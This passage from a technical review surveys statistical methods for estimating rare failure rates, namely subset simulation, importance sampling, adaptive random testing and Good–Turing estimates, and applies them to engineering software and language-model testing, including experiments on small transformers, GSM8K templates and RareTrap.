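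Breitung found that the samples moved the wrong way. A run that misses the more common kind of failure entirely would give an estimate about 110 times too low. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) reports 100 runs on a function built to expose this weakness. The estimates fell into two groups, and runs that never explored the most likely failures gave probability estimates that were far too low.

In another example, the score rose in an ordinary way near the centre of the input space, but one of the two inputs had a much heavier upper tail than would be expected from its central values. Failures in the direction of that tail had a probability of about 2 in a million, but the samples moved towards failures with a probability of a few in a billion, because the early levels contained no information about the tail.

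Breitung also notes that many different scores can describe the same failure region. Older engineering methods search for the most likely point on the region's boundary, so their answer depends only on where that boundary lies. But the path of subset simulation depends on the scores of inputs that pass. When testing a language model, a judge that scores near misses about fraud more harshly than near misses about poisons could steer the search towards fraud, even if it judged every failure correctly. A tester should therefore check how a judge scores passes, as well as how often it is right about failures.

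### Remedies and their costs

One remedy is to start with a proposal with heavier tails, which draws more inputs far from the centre. Gao and Karniadakis use only the heavy-tailed proposal in the first round, then gradually replace it with a narrower one in later rounds. They also remove unnecessary mixture components. Together, these changes reduced the error in the hardest three-region case from 24% to 8%.

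Heavy-tailed proposals are less useful in high dimensions. Nearly all the probability of a normal distribution in d dimensions lies in a thin shell about √d from the centre. A heavy-tailed proposal puts many draws outside this shell, where the importance weights are tiny. Gao and Karniadakis therefore make the tails thinner as the dimension grows, and say that in high dimensions the proposal becomes much like the ordinary one. They tested this only up to 20 dimensions.

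Another remedy is to start from several places at once. Helal and Elvira's method runs several proposals, selects the worst results separately from each, and then refits all the proposals. The separate selection stops one proposal from taking over the search. They tested the method on a function with four failure regions and a failure prevalence of 6.4 in 100,000, using 200 runs per proposal in each round.

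| Number of proposals | Typical relative error |
|---|---|
| 2 | 34% |
| 4 | 4.5% |
| 6 | 3.5% |

With four proposals and ten rounds, Helal and Elvira's method would use about 8,000 runs, while direct sampling would need about 7.7 million for the same error. But the method was accurate only when it had at least as many proposals as there were regions, and a tester wouldn't know how many regions there were. Helal and Elvira ran these comparisons themselves. In their illustration, a competing method with four proposals found only two of the four regions.

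A fitted surrogate model can reduce the number of runs much further. The surrogate is a cheap statistical approximation to the severity score, such as the kriging maps of the previous section. Renganathan and Booth use one to choose where to test and also to calculate the estimate. They split the prevalence into two parts:

p = (rate at which the surrogate predicts failure) + (average of actual result − predicted result).

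The tester can calculate the first part from millions of surrogate predictions without running the real system. The second part uses the real runs and their importance weights to correct the surrogate's mistakes. If the surrogate is good, the correction is small and adds little error.

One test used a function with four failure regions. The five starting points missed three of the regions, but the method found all four within 45 runs. At a prevalence of about 9 in 100,000, the estimated failure rate settled after about 200 runs. Another test simulated a metal shaft under bending and twisting, with five uncertain inputs and a failure rate of about 4.7 in a million. The estimate was close to the true rate after fewer than 100 runs, whereas direct sampling would need about 21 million runs for a relative error of 10%.

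Like any kriging map, the surrogate relies on nearby inputs having similar scores, as when a shaft's strength changes gradually with its diameter. Renganathan and Booth note that the method scales poorly with the number of dimensions, may converge slowly if the score jumps, and doesn't naturally handle discrete inputs. Prompts are discrete and have many dimensions, and their scores may well jump.

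A fourth remedy is to mix the input distribution into the proposal. With probability α the tester draws from a fitted proposal, and otherwise from D. Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, show that this puts a ceiling on the importance weights. Writing F for the fitted proposal,

weight = D(x) / [αF(x) + (1 − α)D(x)] ≤ 1/(1 − α).

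If α is one half, no weight can exceed 2, so a single surprising failure can't dominate the estimate. When the fitted proposal already covers every failure region well, this choice of α requires roughly twice as many runs for the same error.

The mixture can still miss a region. In the example with two equal regions, about 500 of 1,000 runs would come from D to guard against missed regions. These runs are just a small direct sample, with only a 0.05% chance of hitting the region that the fitted proposal misses.

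Renganathan and Booth also mix in D, and they write that their method won't miss any failure region, but their proof covers only the limit as the number of runs goes to infinity. In the test with four regions, the method made 505 runs, of which on average at most about 155 came from D. If a region made up 1 in 100,000 inputs and the surrogate did not predict failures there, those draws would have had about a 0.16% chance of finding it.

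### Simulated vehicles, agents and certification

Machine-learning researchers adopted these methods before large language models were common. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato et al., 2018) trained a program to predict failures, using the failures of weaker, earlier versions of an agent, and then used it to choose tests for the final version in simulated driving and other tasks. This approach works only if the final agent fails in situations similar to those where the earlier versions failed. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb et al., 2019) used multilevel splitting to estimate how often small random changes to an image would fool a classifier.

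Later work has moved from research systems to commercial ones. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) applied two learned search methods to the driving software of a commercial autonomous truck. Both found failures in simulation where direct sampling found none. To help engineers diagnose the failures, the study then looked for patterns of sensor noise shared by them. These results don't establish how common the failures are.

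Certification requires an upper bound on prevalence that holds with a stated confidence after a finite number of runs. The usual binomial bounds don't apply to importance sampling, because each failure counts by its weight instead of counting as one. Dietrich and colleagues derived a replacement for proposals that mix in D. Let Z be the weight of a run if it failed and zero if it passed, and let V be the sample variance of Z. With probability at least 1 − β,

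p ≤ average of Z + √(2V ln(2/β)/n) + 7 ln(2/β) / [3(n − 1)(1 − α)].

The bound was tested on two simulated systems. In the first, a car using adaptive cruise control had to brake without hitting the car ahead. The tested set of starting positions and speeds was supposed to be safe for a car braking at 8 metres per second squared, but the simulated car could brake at only 3. Collisions occurred from 0.845% of the starting conditions, nearly all close to the edge of the set. A surrogate model learned where they were, and the bound's distance from the true rate shrank almost in proportion to 1/n, compared with about 1/√n for a binomial bound from direct sampling.

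The gain was much smaller for the second system, a drone with 12 state variables that had to stay within a range of heights. After a million runs, the importance-sampling bound was 1.38% and the direct-sampling bound was 1.43%, while the true failure rate was about 1.37%. The surrogate had missed some failures, so Dietrich and colleagues drew only 15% of the runs from the fitted proposal.

Neither system tests the bound on very rare failures, where its last term is large relative to the prevalence. At 95% confidence with α at one half, that term is about 17/n even if V is zero, so certifying that prevalence is below one in a million would take more than 17 million runs. By the 3/n rule, direct sampling would take only 3 million runs if none of them failed. Reducing α shrinks the term, but never below about 8.6/n.

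A tighter inequality could reduce these numbers, but a large sample from D would still be necessary. As with the suspicious region in the first section, bounding the failure rate outside a region requires tests outside it. If all (1 − α)n draws from D pass, a hidden region could still have a prevalence of up to 3/((1 − α)n). Importance sampling can therefore measure known failure regions with thousands of times fewer runs than direct sampling, but it can't rule out unknown ones any faster unless the tester has another reason to believe that the score or the surrogate would have revealed them.

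## Studies of real software faults: whether failures cluster and whether spreading tests helps

Adaptive cluster sampling, kriging and multilevel splitting all work better when failing inputs lie close together. Software testers have been checking since the 1980s whether failing inputs cluster this way in real programs. They take a program with a known fault (a mistake in the code), run it on many inputs around one that fails, and plot which others fail too. They have also argued for years about whether clustering justifies spreading tests apart.

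### The shapes of failure regions

One of the more thorough studies, Bishop's *The Variation of Software Survival Time for Different Operational Input Profiles* (1993), analysed 30 known faults in two programs for shutting down a nuclear reactor. It plotted failures on two-dimensional slices through the input space, and all 30 faults produced connected regions. Bishop calls these regions "blobs" but adds that many were angular and elongated. One fault caused a failure on only 1 in 10,000 random inputs, yet its failure region filled some slices completely, because the fault depended on only one or two input variables and the rest could take any value.

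These shapes come from the way programs calculate. Suppose a program adds two inputs, and a later step goes wrong whenever the sum is between 10 and 11. Every pair of inputs with such a sum fails, so the failures form a diagonal strip. If the program ignores the sum whenever an alarm is on, part of the strip gives correct outputs and the region has a sharp edge there. *Analytical Derivation of Software Failure Regions* (Shimeall, Bolchoz and Griffin, 1991) describes a failure region as the set of inputs for which the program reaches the faulty code, the code produces a wrong internal value, and that value affects the output. One fault can produce several separate regions. Bishop expects this when the values computed before the fault jump, or rise and fall, as the inputs change.

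Other studies also found that failures tend to cluster. *Code Coverage of Adaptive Random Testing* (Chen, Kuo and colleagues, 2013) cites work on wrong conditions in program decisions, on missile-launch programs, and on a large collection of faulty programs written by many programmers in several languages. Most failure regions in that collection were connected.

This is good evidence for clustering in numerical programs, but weaker evidence about rare failures. Bishop warns that the reactor programs were fairly simple, and that many of the faults were large ones found during development, unlike those that remain in finished software. Researchers can only map a fault that somebody has found, and faults that cause failures over large regions are easier to find. The explanation also relies on smooth arithmetic between input and output, so it gives little reason to expect the same shapes in a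 language model's failures.

Clustering also affects the timing of failures. When Bishop fed the reactor programs unrelated random inputs, the chance of a failure didn't depend on how long a program had run without one. Real reactor readings change gradually, so Bishop also let the inputs drift in small random steps. The average failure rate was about the same, but the chance of a failure fell as the time since the last one grew. A long run of similar inputs without a failure is therefore weaker evidence of reliability than the same number of independent inputs without one. If failures arrive in bursts of 50, the run is equivalent to roughly a fiftieth as many independent tests.

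The failure rate depends on the input distribution. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, had AI agents write many versions of a program that decides from radar points whether to launch an interceptor missile. They ran a million tests with points drawn evenly from a square. *Impact of input distribution on faults experienced* (2026) describes a rerun of these tests on a few of the programs, with the points concentrated towards the centre of the square. The failure rate of three programs rose to 3.9 times its earlier value, while that of another, written in Python, fell. Changing only the random seed altered the rate by 10–20%. A test that covers the input space evenly can therefore give a poor estimate of how often failures occur in use, even for an ordinary program with a handful of faults.

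### Adaptive random testing

If failing inputs are close together, passing inputs are too, so an input far from every earlier pass is more likely to fail than one near an earlier pass. Adaptive random testing is a simple way to choose such distant inputs. Chen, Leung and Mak (2004) tested the following version in *Adaptive Random Testing*.

1. Run one random input.
2. If it passes, draw ten random candidates without running them.
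3. For each candidate, measure the distance to the nearest input already run.
4. Run the candidate for which this distance is largest.
5. Repeat from step 2 until a test fails.

Suppose inputs range from 0 to 100 and the tests at 20 and 70 have passed. With three candidates instead of ten, say 30, 48 and 95, the distances to the nearest earlier test are 10, 22 and 25, so the method tests 95 next. The method is only weakly adaptive because, until a test fails, it has no information about earlier tests beyond their locations and the fact that they passed.

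Chen, Leung and Mak tried spreading tests on 12 published numerical programs of 30 to 200 statements, each with one to four inputs. They put three to nine artificial errors into each program and measured the average number of tests up to the first failure, over 3,000 repetitions. The table gives the results for seven of the programs. For the other five, spreading the tests reduced this average by 42% to 45%.

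| Program | Number of inputs | Failure rate | Random tests to first failure | Adaptive random tests | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| el2 | 4 | 1 in 1,449 | 1,431 | 686 | 52% |
| cel | 4 | 1 in 3,012 | 3,065 | 1,608 | 48% |
| airy | 1 | 1 in 1,397 | 1,381 | 799 | 42% |
| plgndr | 3 | 1 in 2,717 | 2,742 | 1,807 | 34% |
| gammq | 2 | 1 in 1,205 | 1,220 | 1,081 | 11% |
| golden | 3 | 1 in 1,818 | 1,861 | 1,830 | 2% |
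| sncndn | 2 | 1 in 616 | 636 | 629 | 1% |

The savings for golden and sncndn are within the margin of error. Their failing inputs may be scattered, in which case an input's distance from earlier passing tests does not help predict whether it will fail.

### Why spreading can only halve the search

Researchers then invented many other ways to spread tests, and the best of them also cut the number of tests needed by about 50%. In *An upper bound on software testing effectiveness*, Chen and Merkel (2008) explained this limit by showing that even a tester who knows the exact size, shape and orientation of the failure region, but not its location, can't do much better than halve the expected number of tests that random testing needs.

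In *Adaptive Random Testing: the ART of Test Case Diversity*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2009) explain the result with a grid. If the failure region fills a share p of the input space, the best the tester can do is space the tests so that the region contains exactly one grid point wherever it lies. Such a grid has about 1/p points. The point that fails is equally likely to be anywhere in the running order, so on average the tester reaches it about halfway through, after 1/(2p) tests. Random testing needs 1/p tests on average because it keeps landing in places that earlier tests have ruled out.

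The general argument takes only a few lines. If the region is equally likely to be anywhere, each test hits it with probability p, so k tests have found it with probability at most kp. The expected number of tests is the sum, over k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of the probability that the first k tests all passed. Therefore

expected tests ≥ Σ (1 − kp), summing from k = 0 to 1/p, = (1/p + 1)/2.

For a region that makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs, this is about 50,000 tests, against 100,000 for random testing.

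The 52% saving on el2 can exceed this limit because the limit is an average over all possible locations, and the failures in el2 are in one fixed place. Adaptive random testing tends to try the edges of the input space early, because an input at the edge has neighbours on only one side. It would find a failure region near an edge sooner than average, which may be what happened with el2.

As with survey grids, spreading tests gives almost no benefit when the budget is far below 1/p, even though the best possible spread halves the search. The table compares random tests with that spread for budgets of different sizes relative to 1/p.

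| Number of tests × p | Random tests: chance of a failure | Best possible spread |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 0.5 | 39% | 50% |
| 1 | 63% | 100% |
| 2 | 86% | 100% |

To do better than the right-hand column, the tester needs information about where the failure region lies, such as a prior over categories or a severity score that rises near the region.

### The dispute over cost and realism

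Arcuri and Briand (2011), in *Adaptive Random Testing: An Illusion of Effectiveness*, criticized adaptive random testing after running the largest experiment on it up to then, with 3,727 artificially faulty programs and nearly ten trillion tests. They objected that all the earlier evidence came from simulations or from programs with unreasonably high failure rates. The programs of Chen, Leung and Mak had such rates, since even the most reliable failed about once in 3,000 inputs. When Arcuri and Briand measured the chance of finding a failure with a small, fixed number of tests, adaptive random testing did only slightly better than random testing, as expected from the table above.

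Their other objection was the time spent calculating distances. With ten candidates per test, the nth test requires 10(n − 1) distance calculations, so n tests require about 5n². That is 5 million for 1,000 tests and 12.5 billion for 50,000. On a small program that classifies triangles, a standard software-testing exercise, random testing found failures within a few milliseconds, while adaptive random testing took prohibitively long.

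Under Chen and Merkel's limit, spreading at best halves the number of tests, so it saves time only when choosing a test takes less time than running one. *On the Efficiency of Automated Testing* makes a similar argument about systematic testing, and proves an upper limit on how long the analysis can take before random testing becomes more efficient.

Defenders of the method have reduced its computing time in several ways. One, called forgetting, is to compare each candidate with only a fixed number of the most recent tests, so the time per test stops growing. Chen, Kuo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which forgetting did little harm to failure detection. That result is unlikely to hold for rare failures. If the failure region makes up 1 in 100,000 inputs and each candidate is compared with only the last 1,000 tests, spreading those tests apart raises their combined chance of hitting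 the region from 0.995% to at most 1%.

For a language model, the time spent calculating distances matters less, because running a test takes far longer. A graphics processor can compare 12.5 billion pairs of text vectors in minutes. But the tester would also have to produce 500,000 candidate prompts, and a vector for each, to avoid at most 50,000 runs of the model. This could be worthwhile if each test is a long agent task and candidates are easy to generate. Arcuri and Briand's objection about failure rates is harder to answer, since the gain almost disappears when the number of tests is far below 1/p.

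Bertrand Meyer, whose group had extended adaptive random testing to object-oriented programs, accepted part of the criticism. Arcuri and Briand had pointed out that the group's version took 1.6 times as long as random testing to find the first fault, although it needed fewer tests. In *Testing insights*, Meyer replies that the group's paper had reported this prominently, but agrees that the number of tests is a poor measure and that the number of faults found in a given time is what matters.

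Meyer objects to artificial faults because programs that insert them are good at producing slips, such as a minus sign in place of a plus, that compilers or simple tests catch easily. Meyer doubts that these programs reproduce the errors of logic that matter in practice, and says that the group tests only delivered software with real faults. The objection is reasonable, but it applies to both sides, because Chen, Leung and Mak also used artificial errors.

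Real software does not guarantee rare failures either. *On the number and nature of faults found by random testing* reports 1,215 hours of random tests on 27 components written in the programming language Eiffel. The first failure usually came within 30 seconds. So experiments with artificial faults may have the wrong kinds of fault, and experiments on real software may have failures that are much too common. Neither gives strong evidence about whether spreading tests helps find failures that occur on 1 in 100,000 inputs, and the mathematical limit is a better guide for those.

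### Distances between inputs that aren't numbers

Most of these experiments used numerical inputs and ordinary straight-line distance. Chen, Kuo and colleagues argue in their 2009 paper that a distance measure should indicate how likely two inputs are to fail together. If it doesn't, adaptive random testing takes more computation than random testing and offers no benefit over it.

For other inputs, they suggest listing the features that should affect the program's behaviour and counting how many differ between two inputs. In their example, a program recognises objects by shape, colour and size. A small red cube and a large red sphere differ in shape and size, so the distance between them is 2. Dark red and light red count as the same colour if the program treats them alike. A tester could do the same with prompts by listing topic, language, length and task type. This avoids text embeddings,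 which Huang and colleagues found to be a poor basis for estimating failure rates, but it can only separate prompts by features the tester has thought of.

Chen, Kuo and colleagues later used this distance to test ten UNIX utilities, including programs that sort files and print calendars. With the same number of tests, up to 1,000, adaptive random testing usually ran more of the code than random testing. They conclude that adaptive random testing gives more confidence in a program's reliability even when no test fails. Higher coverage makes it more likely that a test has reached a faulty line, but it doesn't give an upper bound on the prevalence of failures, because rarely used code counts as much toward coverage as code that runs every day.

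### Estimating the failures not yet found

The Eiffel experiment produced more than 6 million failures, most of them repeats of the same faults. Different runs found different faults, although the number found in a given time was fairly predictable. A tester therefore wants to know how likely the next test is to reveal a new fault.

Ecologists face the same question when they catch insects and wonder how many species they have missed. In 2018 the computer scientist Marcel Böhme applied their methods to fuzzing, which means running a program on huge numbers of automatically generated inputs. Each kind of behaviour, such as a path through the code or a type of crash, counts as a species. Let f₁ be the number of kinds seen exactly once in n random tests. The Good–Turing estimate, named after the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is

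chance that the next test shows a new kind ≈ f₁/n.

The reason is that, if we shuffle the n tests, the last one shows a new kind only when no other test shows that kind. There are f₁ such tests, so the probability is f₁/n. If kind i has probability pᵢ, the expected value of f₁/n is Σ pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹, which is exactly the probability that a test shows a new kind after n − 1 others. The estimate requires no assumption about how many kinds exist or how common they are.

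Suppose 100,000 random prompts produce 60 failures, which a person sorts into 12 kinds. Five kinds appear once and three appear twice. The estimated prevalence of failures is 60 in 100,000, but the chance that the next prompt produces a new kind of failure is about 5 in 100,000. If the developer completely fixes all 12 kinds and breaks nothing else, the estimated prevalence falls to the same 5 in 100,000. The standard error of that estimate is roughly √(f₁ + 2f₂)/n, or 3.3 in 100,000, where f₁ and f₂ are the numbers of kinds seen once and twice and n is the number of prompts.

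The estimate depends on how finely the person sorts failures into kinds. If each poison counts as its own kind, more kinds will appear only once and the estimate will rise. Coarser sorting lowers the estimate, but fixing the examples found is then less likely to fix the whole kind.

If no test has failed and only failures count as kinds, f₁ is zero. Böhme avoids this by counting passing behaviours too. The first failure would itself be a new behaviour, so the chance of any new behaviour is an upper limit on the chance of a first failure. For random tests, this limit is usually looser than the 3/n rule. For example, if ten behaviours each appeared once in n tests, the estimate would be 10/n.

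### How adaptive search biases the estimate

The Good–Turing estimate assumes independent draws from one fixed distribution. Most modern fuzzers break this assumption because they keep inputs that reached new code and make small changes to them, so the probability of each kind of input changes during the search. Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz showed in 2021 that the ordinary estimates are then systematically too low, so an engineer who stops when the estimate looks safe may stop far too early. They proposed new estimators that account for the changing probabilities.

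This bias can be large. In the earlier example, suppose the tester tries ten rewrites of each of the five prompts whose failures were seen only once, and some rewrites of each prompt fail in the same way as the original. No kind of failure now appears only once, so the estimate drops from 5 in 100,000 to zero, even though the 50 extra tests were all close to known failures and provide no information about the rest of the input space.

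Even a corrected estimate for a fuzzer gives only the chance of a discovery when the fuzzer chooses the inputs. This helps an engineer decide when to stop the search, but it isn't the probability that users will meet a new failure. Estimating that probability requires random draws from the input distribution D, with f₁ counted in those draws alone.

An adaptive search can still legitimately lower the estimate if it runs separately and doesn't start from the random sample's failures. The tester then counts the kinds that appear exactly once in the random sample and never in the adaptive search, and divides by the size of the random sample. The shuffling argument still applies, with everything the adaptive search found treated as already known. If a separate red-teaming program had found three of the five kinds in the example, the estimated chance of meeting a kind that neither the program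 nor the random sample had found would be 2 in 100,000.

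## Language-model experiments that check rates against direct sampling

Researchers have also tested rare-event methods on language models whose true failure rate they can measure by running the model until they have counted enough failures. Measuring a rate of one in a billion this way takes billions of runs, so the experiments use either very small models or failures that aren't very rare.

### Single-token outputs of small models

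Wu and Hilton designed the test that later work builds on. Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step the model assigns every token in its vocabulary a number called a logit, and in this experiment it always outputs the token with the highest logit. A "failure" means the model outputs a chosen target token after a random input. Such an output is harmless, but a program can recognise it without error, so the experiment needs no judge.

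The models were transformers with one, two or four layers and a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens. Each of the eight input distributions produced inputs of 21 to 34 tokens, with each token chosen independently. One made strings of hexadecimal characters, and another put Spanish words in random order. Wu and Hilton ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs from each distribution. For each combination of model and distribution, they then picked up to 256 target tokens with rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

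Each method had about 65,536 runs to estimate a rate, too few for direct sampling to produce even the most common target once on average.

Two of the methods search for inputs that produce the target and correct the count with importance weights. Token reweighting measures how much each token tends to raise the target's logit in each position, then draws the helpful tokens more often, but it still chooses the token in each position independently. The random walk changes one token at a time and favours inputs that have a high target logit and are likely under the input distribution. It can find combinations that token reweighting misses, such as inputs whose last two tokens have to match.

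Recombination uses activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, instead of searching for failing inputs. It runs the model on 65,536 ordinary inputs, records the activations just before the output, and splits each set into two parts. It then pairs every first part with every second part, which gives 4.3 billion artificial sets of activations, and counts how many would make the model output the target. If the two parts are independent and contribute equally to the failure, estimating a failure rate of p takes only about 1/√p runs, or roughly 32,000 for a rate of one in a billion. A fourth method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit.

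For a true rate p and an estimate e, Wu and Hilton scored each method by the loss

p/e − ln(p/e) − 1,

which is zero when the estimate is exact and depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. The table gives the average loss over the eight distributions. The first column shows the best constant guess, which stands in for direct sampling.

| Model | Constant guess | Bell curve | Recombination | Token reweighting | Random walk |
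|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 layer | 2.49 | 2.36 | 1.70 | 1.37 | 1.55 |
| 2 layers | 2.59 | 2.50 | 2.09 | 1.70 | 1.65 |
| 4 layers | 2.62 | 2.48 | 2.16 | 1.92 | 1.48 |

The two input searches did best at every size, but none of the methods was accurate. A method would get a loss of 1.48 if it underestimated every rate by a factor of 3.8, or overestimated every rate by a factor of 11. For the constant guess on the same model, the equivalent factors are 5.3 and 36.

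The random walk overtook token reweighting as the models grew, probably because larger models respond more to combinations of tokens. The results varied a lot between input distributions. On the four-layer model, the random walk had a loss of 0.55, compared with 2.30 for token reweighting, on prompts that match letters to words ("A for American R for Return"). On the Spanish words, token reweighting had the lower loss, 1.66 compared with 2.19.

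Recombination still did worse than the input searches when given many more runs, so its main problem is that the two parts of the activations aren't independent. Wu and Hilton remain interested in methods like recombination because an input search must find at least one failing input. They give the example of a model that outputs a cryptographic hash of its input. No feasible search would find an input with a particular hash, but treating the hash as a random number gives the rate at which it should occur.

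### Estimates of zero

When a method finds no failures, its estimate is zero and the loss is infinite. Wu and Hilton avoided this by adjusting each method's estimates with a formula, which among other things raised every zero to a small positive number. They fitted the formula using the true rates of the other target tokens. A tester facing a new failure wouldn't have true rates to fit to.

Parulekar and Liu repeated the comparison on the same models and distributions without this adjustment. They used a loss that stays finite when the estimate is zero, with a setting for how much more heavily it penalizes underestimates than overestimates. They also fixed a bug in the recombination code, which improved its results.

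The paper's own method applies multilevel splitting to activations. Its severity score is the target's logit minus the highest other logit, so the target has the highest logit once the score reaches zero.

The method starts with 2,000 sets of activations from ordinary inputs. Each round keeps the 40% with the highest scores, copies them at random until there are 2,000 again, and moves each copy 900 small random steps. Estimating a rate of one in a billion takes about 23 rounds, or about 41 million steps. Each step runs only the last stage of the model, but the method is still slow. On the two-layer model it took 408 seconds per target, compared with 132 for the random walk, 72 for token reweighting and 1.3 for recombination.

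The next table gives the average losses under two settings. The loss for a tenfold underestimate is about the same as for a tenfold overestimate in the first setting and nearly five times as large in the second. Losses are comparable only within a setting.

| Setting and model | Random walk | Token reweighting | Recombination | Splitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal cost, 1 layer | 456 | 225 | 67 | 17 |
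| Equal cost, 2 layers | 453 | 443 | 54 | 51 |
| Equal cost, 4 layers | 380 | 707 | 47 | 28 |
| Underestimates cost more, 1 layer | 312,000 | 83,800 | 8 | 670 |
| Underestimates cost more, 2 layers | 285,000 | 338,000 | 2,017 | 20,500 |
| Underestimates cost more, 4 layers | 279,000 | 538,000 | 857 | 4,547 |

The input searches, which ranked first in the original comparison, now rank last under both settings. They often found no input that produced the rarest targets, and without the adjustment the resulting estimates of zero count in full. This matters for safety testing because a tester who gets an estimate of zero may think the failure is impossible.

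The choice between the other two methods depends on how serious an underestimate would be. Splitting has less bias, but its errors vary more from one target to another. Recombination usually overestimates, particularly for the rarest targets, so it seldom incurs the heavier penalty for underestimating. Someone deciding whether a model is safe to release might therefore reasonably prefer recombination, though it would also raise more false alarms.

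Repeating a run doesn't show how far its estimate is from the true rate. Parulekar and Liu ran both methods five times on each of 264 targets, some of which they chose because splitting had badly underestimated their rates. For a typical target, the five splitting estimates differed by at most about 25%. But the errors typically varied between targets by a factor of 5 to more than 1,000, depending on the model and distribution. Repeated runs also gave similar but wrong estimates in the cross-entropy experiments with three failure regions.

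Much of the error comes from the distribution that the method assumes for activations. For the hexadecimal inputs, assuming a bell curve made the estimates at least 1,000 times too low for 11 of 12 targets. The method's default, a distribution with heavier tails, reduced this to one target. The method may also count activations that no real input can produce.

The brute-force rates are uncertain for the rarest targets. At a rate of one in a billion, 4.3 billion runs yield about four hits, so the brute-force estimate has a relative error of about 48%. When Parulekar and Liu dropped the targets with the fewest hits, splitting no longer always beat recombination with equal compute.

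### Maths questions where errors cluster

The next experiment uses complete answers from more capable models, but the failures are less rare. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) turned school maths problems from GSM8K into templates by replacing the names and numbers with blanks. Filling in the blanks gave about 100,000 equally likely questions per template. The experiment used nine templates and three fairly small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gpt-oss-20b with little reasoning, and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite.

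Kim and colleagues had a model answer each question several times and took the most common answer as its final answer. The model failed if that answer was wrong or if there was a tie. Voting removes most occasional slips and leaves the questions that a model consistently gets wrong. To limit how many answers the model had to generate, they stored 16 to 40 answers per question and drew the votes from those.

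The failures were strongly clustered. In a problem about a juggler, 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. In a problem about mixing sugar and water, 86% of Qwen's failures occurred when the number for cups of water in the ratio was 1, because the model then unnecessarily converted cups into teaspoons. In a third problem, 81% of Gemini's failures involved the number 35, and the model repeatedly got 35 × 43 wrong.

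Like a failure region that Bishop found in reactor software, these regions depend on only one or two variables. Two juggling questions with the fractions 2/7 and 3/7 are nearly identical as text but differ in the one feature that matters for failure.

Kim and colleagues used the cross-entropy method to learn which values cause failures when filled into a question's blanks. The method starts by drawing the values for each blank uniformly. After each batch, it raises the probability of values that appeared in failed questions, separately for each blank. To estimate the failure rate, they drew a final sample from the learned distribution, mixed in some uniform draws, and applied importance weights.

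The largest saving over direct sampling was 156-fold, for Gemini on the problem with 35 × 43. The saving grew with the number of votes, because voting concentrates the failures. For Qwen on one template, the method needed 3.7 times fewer runs than direct sampling with 4 votes per question and 16.4 times fewer with 16 votes. On that template, with the full set of votes, Qwen failed on 0.0614% of questions and gpt-oss-20b on 0.0254%. Both would score above 99.9% on a standard test, although Qwen fails 2.4 times as often as gpt-oss-20b.

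At Qwen's rate, direct sampling takes about 16 million votes for a relative error of 1%, which means drawing each of the 100,000 questions about 160 times. For a template this small, a tester could run every question instead, as Kim and colleagues did to see where the failures lay. The method's savings over direct sampling would be more useful for templates with far more possible questions.

It also depends on finding failures early. This version has no severity score, so it learns only from questions that failed. If a batch contains none, the proposal doesn't change. At gpt-oss-20b's rate, a first batch of 10,000 questions would contain two or three failures. At 1 in 100,000, the "five nines" of the title, it would usually contain none. Kim and colleagues left out model and template combinations with too few failures, and the rates they estimated were mostly between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000.

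Their cost comparison includes only settings whose 99% intervals contained the true rate close to 99% of the time. A tester who doesn't know the true rate can't filter out bad settings this way.

### RareTrap: splitting on whole answers

Subset simulation needs inputs that can change by small amounts, which is awkward for text. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) get around this with RareTrap, a system that makes small changes to a list of numbers and then turns the list into a prompt.

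1. Draw 200 numbers from a standard normal distribution.
2. Use a fixed set of random matrices to turn them into 40 points in the embedding space of a small language model, where each token has its own position.
3. Replace each point with the nearest token, and join the 40 tokens into a prompt.
4. Send the prompt to the model under test and score its answer.

The small model, which Eshra and colleagues call the surrogate, supplies only the tokens and their positions. The same 200 numbers always produce the same prompt, so the normal distribution determines each prompt's probability. The prompts are strings of tokens with no intended meaning. RareTrap needs only the tested model's answers.

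The failures it looks for are answers of at least 20,000 tokens, which waste computing time, and extremely repetitive answers. To measure repetition, the program calculates the share of two-token sequences in an answer that are distinct, does the same for three-token and four-token sequences, and subtracts the product of the three shares from 1. An answer counts as a failure if its score is at least 0.99, which happens, for example, when only about 21% of the sequences of each length are distinct.

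RareTrap begins with 200 prompts. If at least 20 of them cause a failure, it reports the share that did and stops. Otherwise it raises the sample to 1,000 and starts subset simulation. The tests covered ten open models, each with two surrogates and both kinds of failure, for 40 combinations. In 16 of these, RareTrap stopped after the first 200 prompts because the failure wasn't rare. Phi-4-reasoning, for example, ran past 20,000 tokens on all 200 prompts.

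Eshra and colleagues ran RareTrap five times on each of four combinations, two for length and two for repetition, and compared the estimates with direct sampling. In all four, the average estimate fell inside the 95% interval from direct sampling, as did most of the estimates from individual runs. They claim accuracy only for the range of rates in these four checks and describe estimates of much rarer failures as unvalidated.

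They also raised the length threshold for four combinations, and the results suggest how large the errors can be. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the estimated chance of exceeding 20,000 tokens was 0.93%, but the estimated chance of reaching 100,000 was 1.5%. For Qwen3-14B, the estimate rose from 0.39% at 20,000 tokens to 0.76% at 32,768. Any answer that reaches the higher threshold has also passed the lower one, so if the prompts come from the same distribution, the true rate can't be larger at the higher threshold and at least one estimate in each pair must be well off. Errors approaching a factor of two are probably not unusual.

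RareTrap also works on commercial models available to outsiders only through a paid interface. These models' outputs were partly random, so the estimates average over both prompts and runs.

| Model and reasoning effort | Threshold in tokens | Estimated rate | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, medium | 6,000 | 2.33 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, high | 20,000 | 3.35 in 10,000 | 3,700 |
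| GPT-5.4, extra high | 20,000 | 131 in 10,000 | 1,900 |

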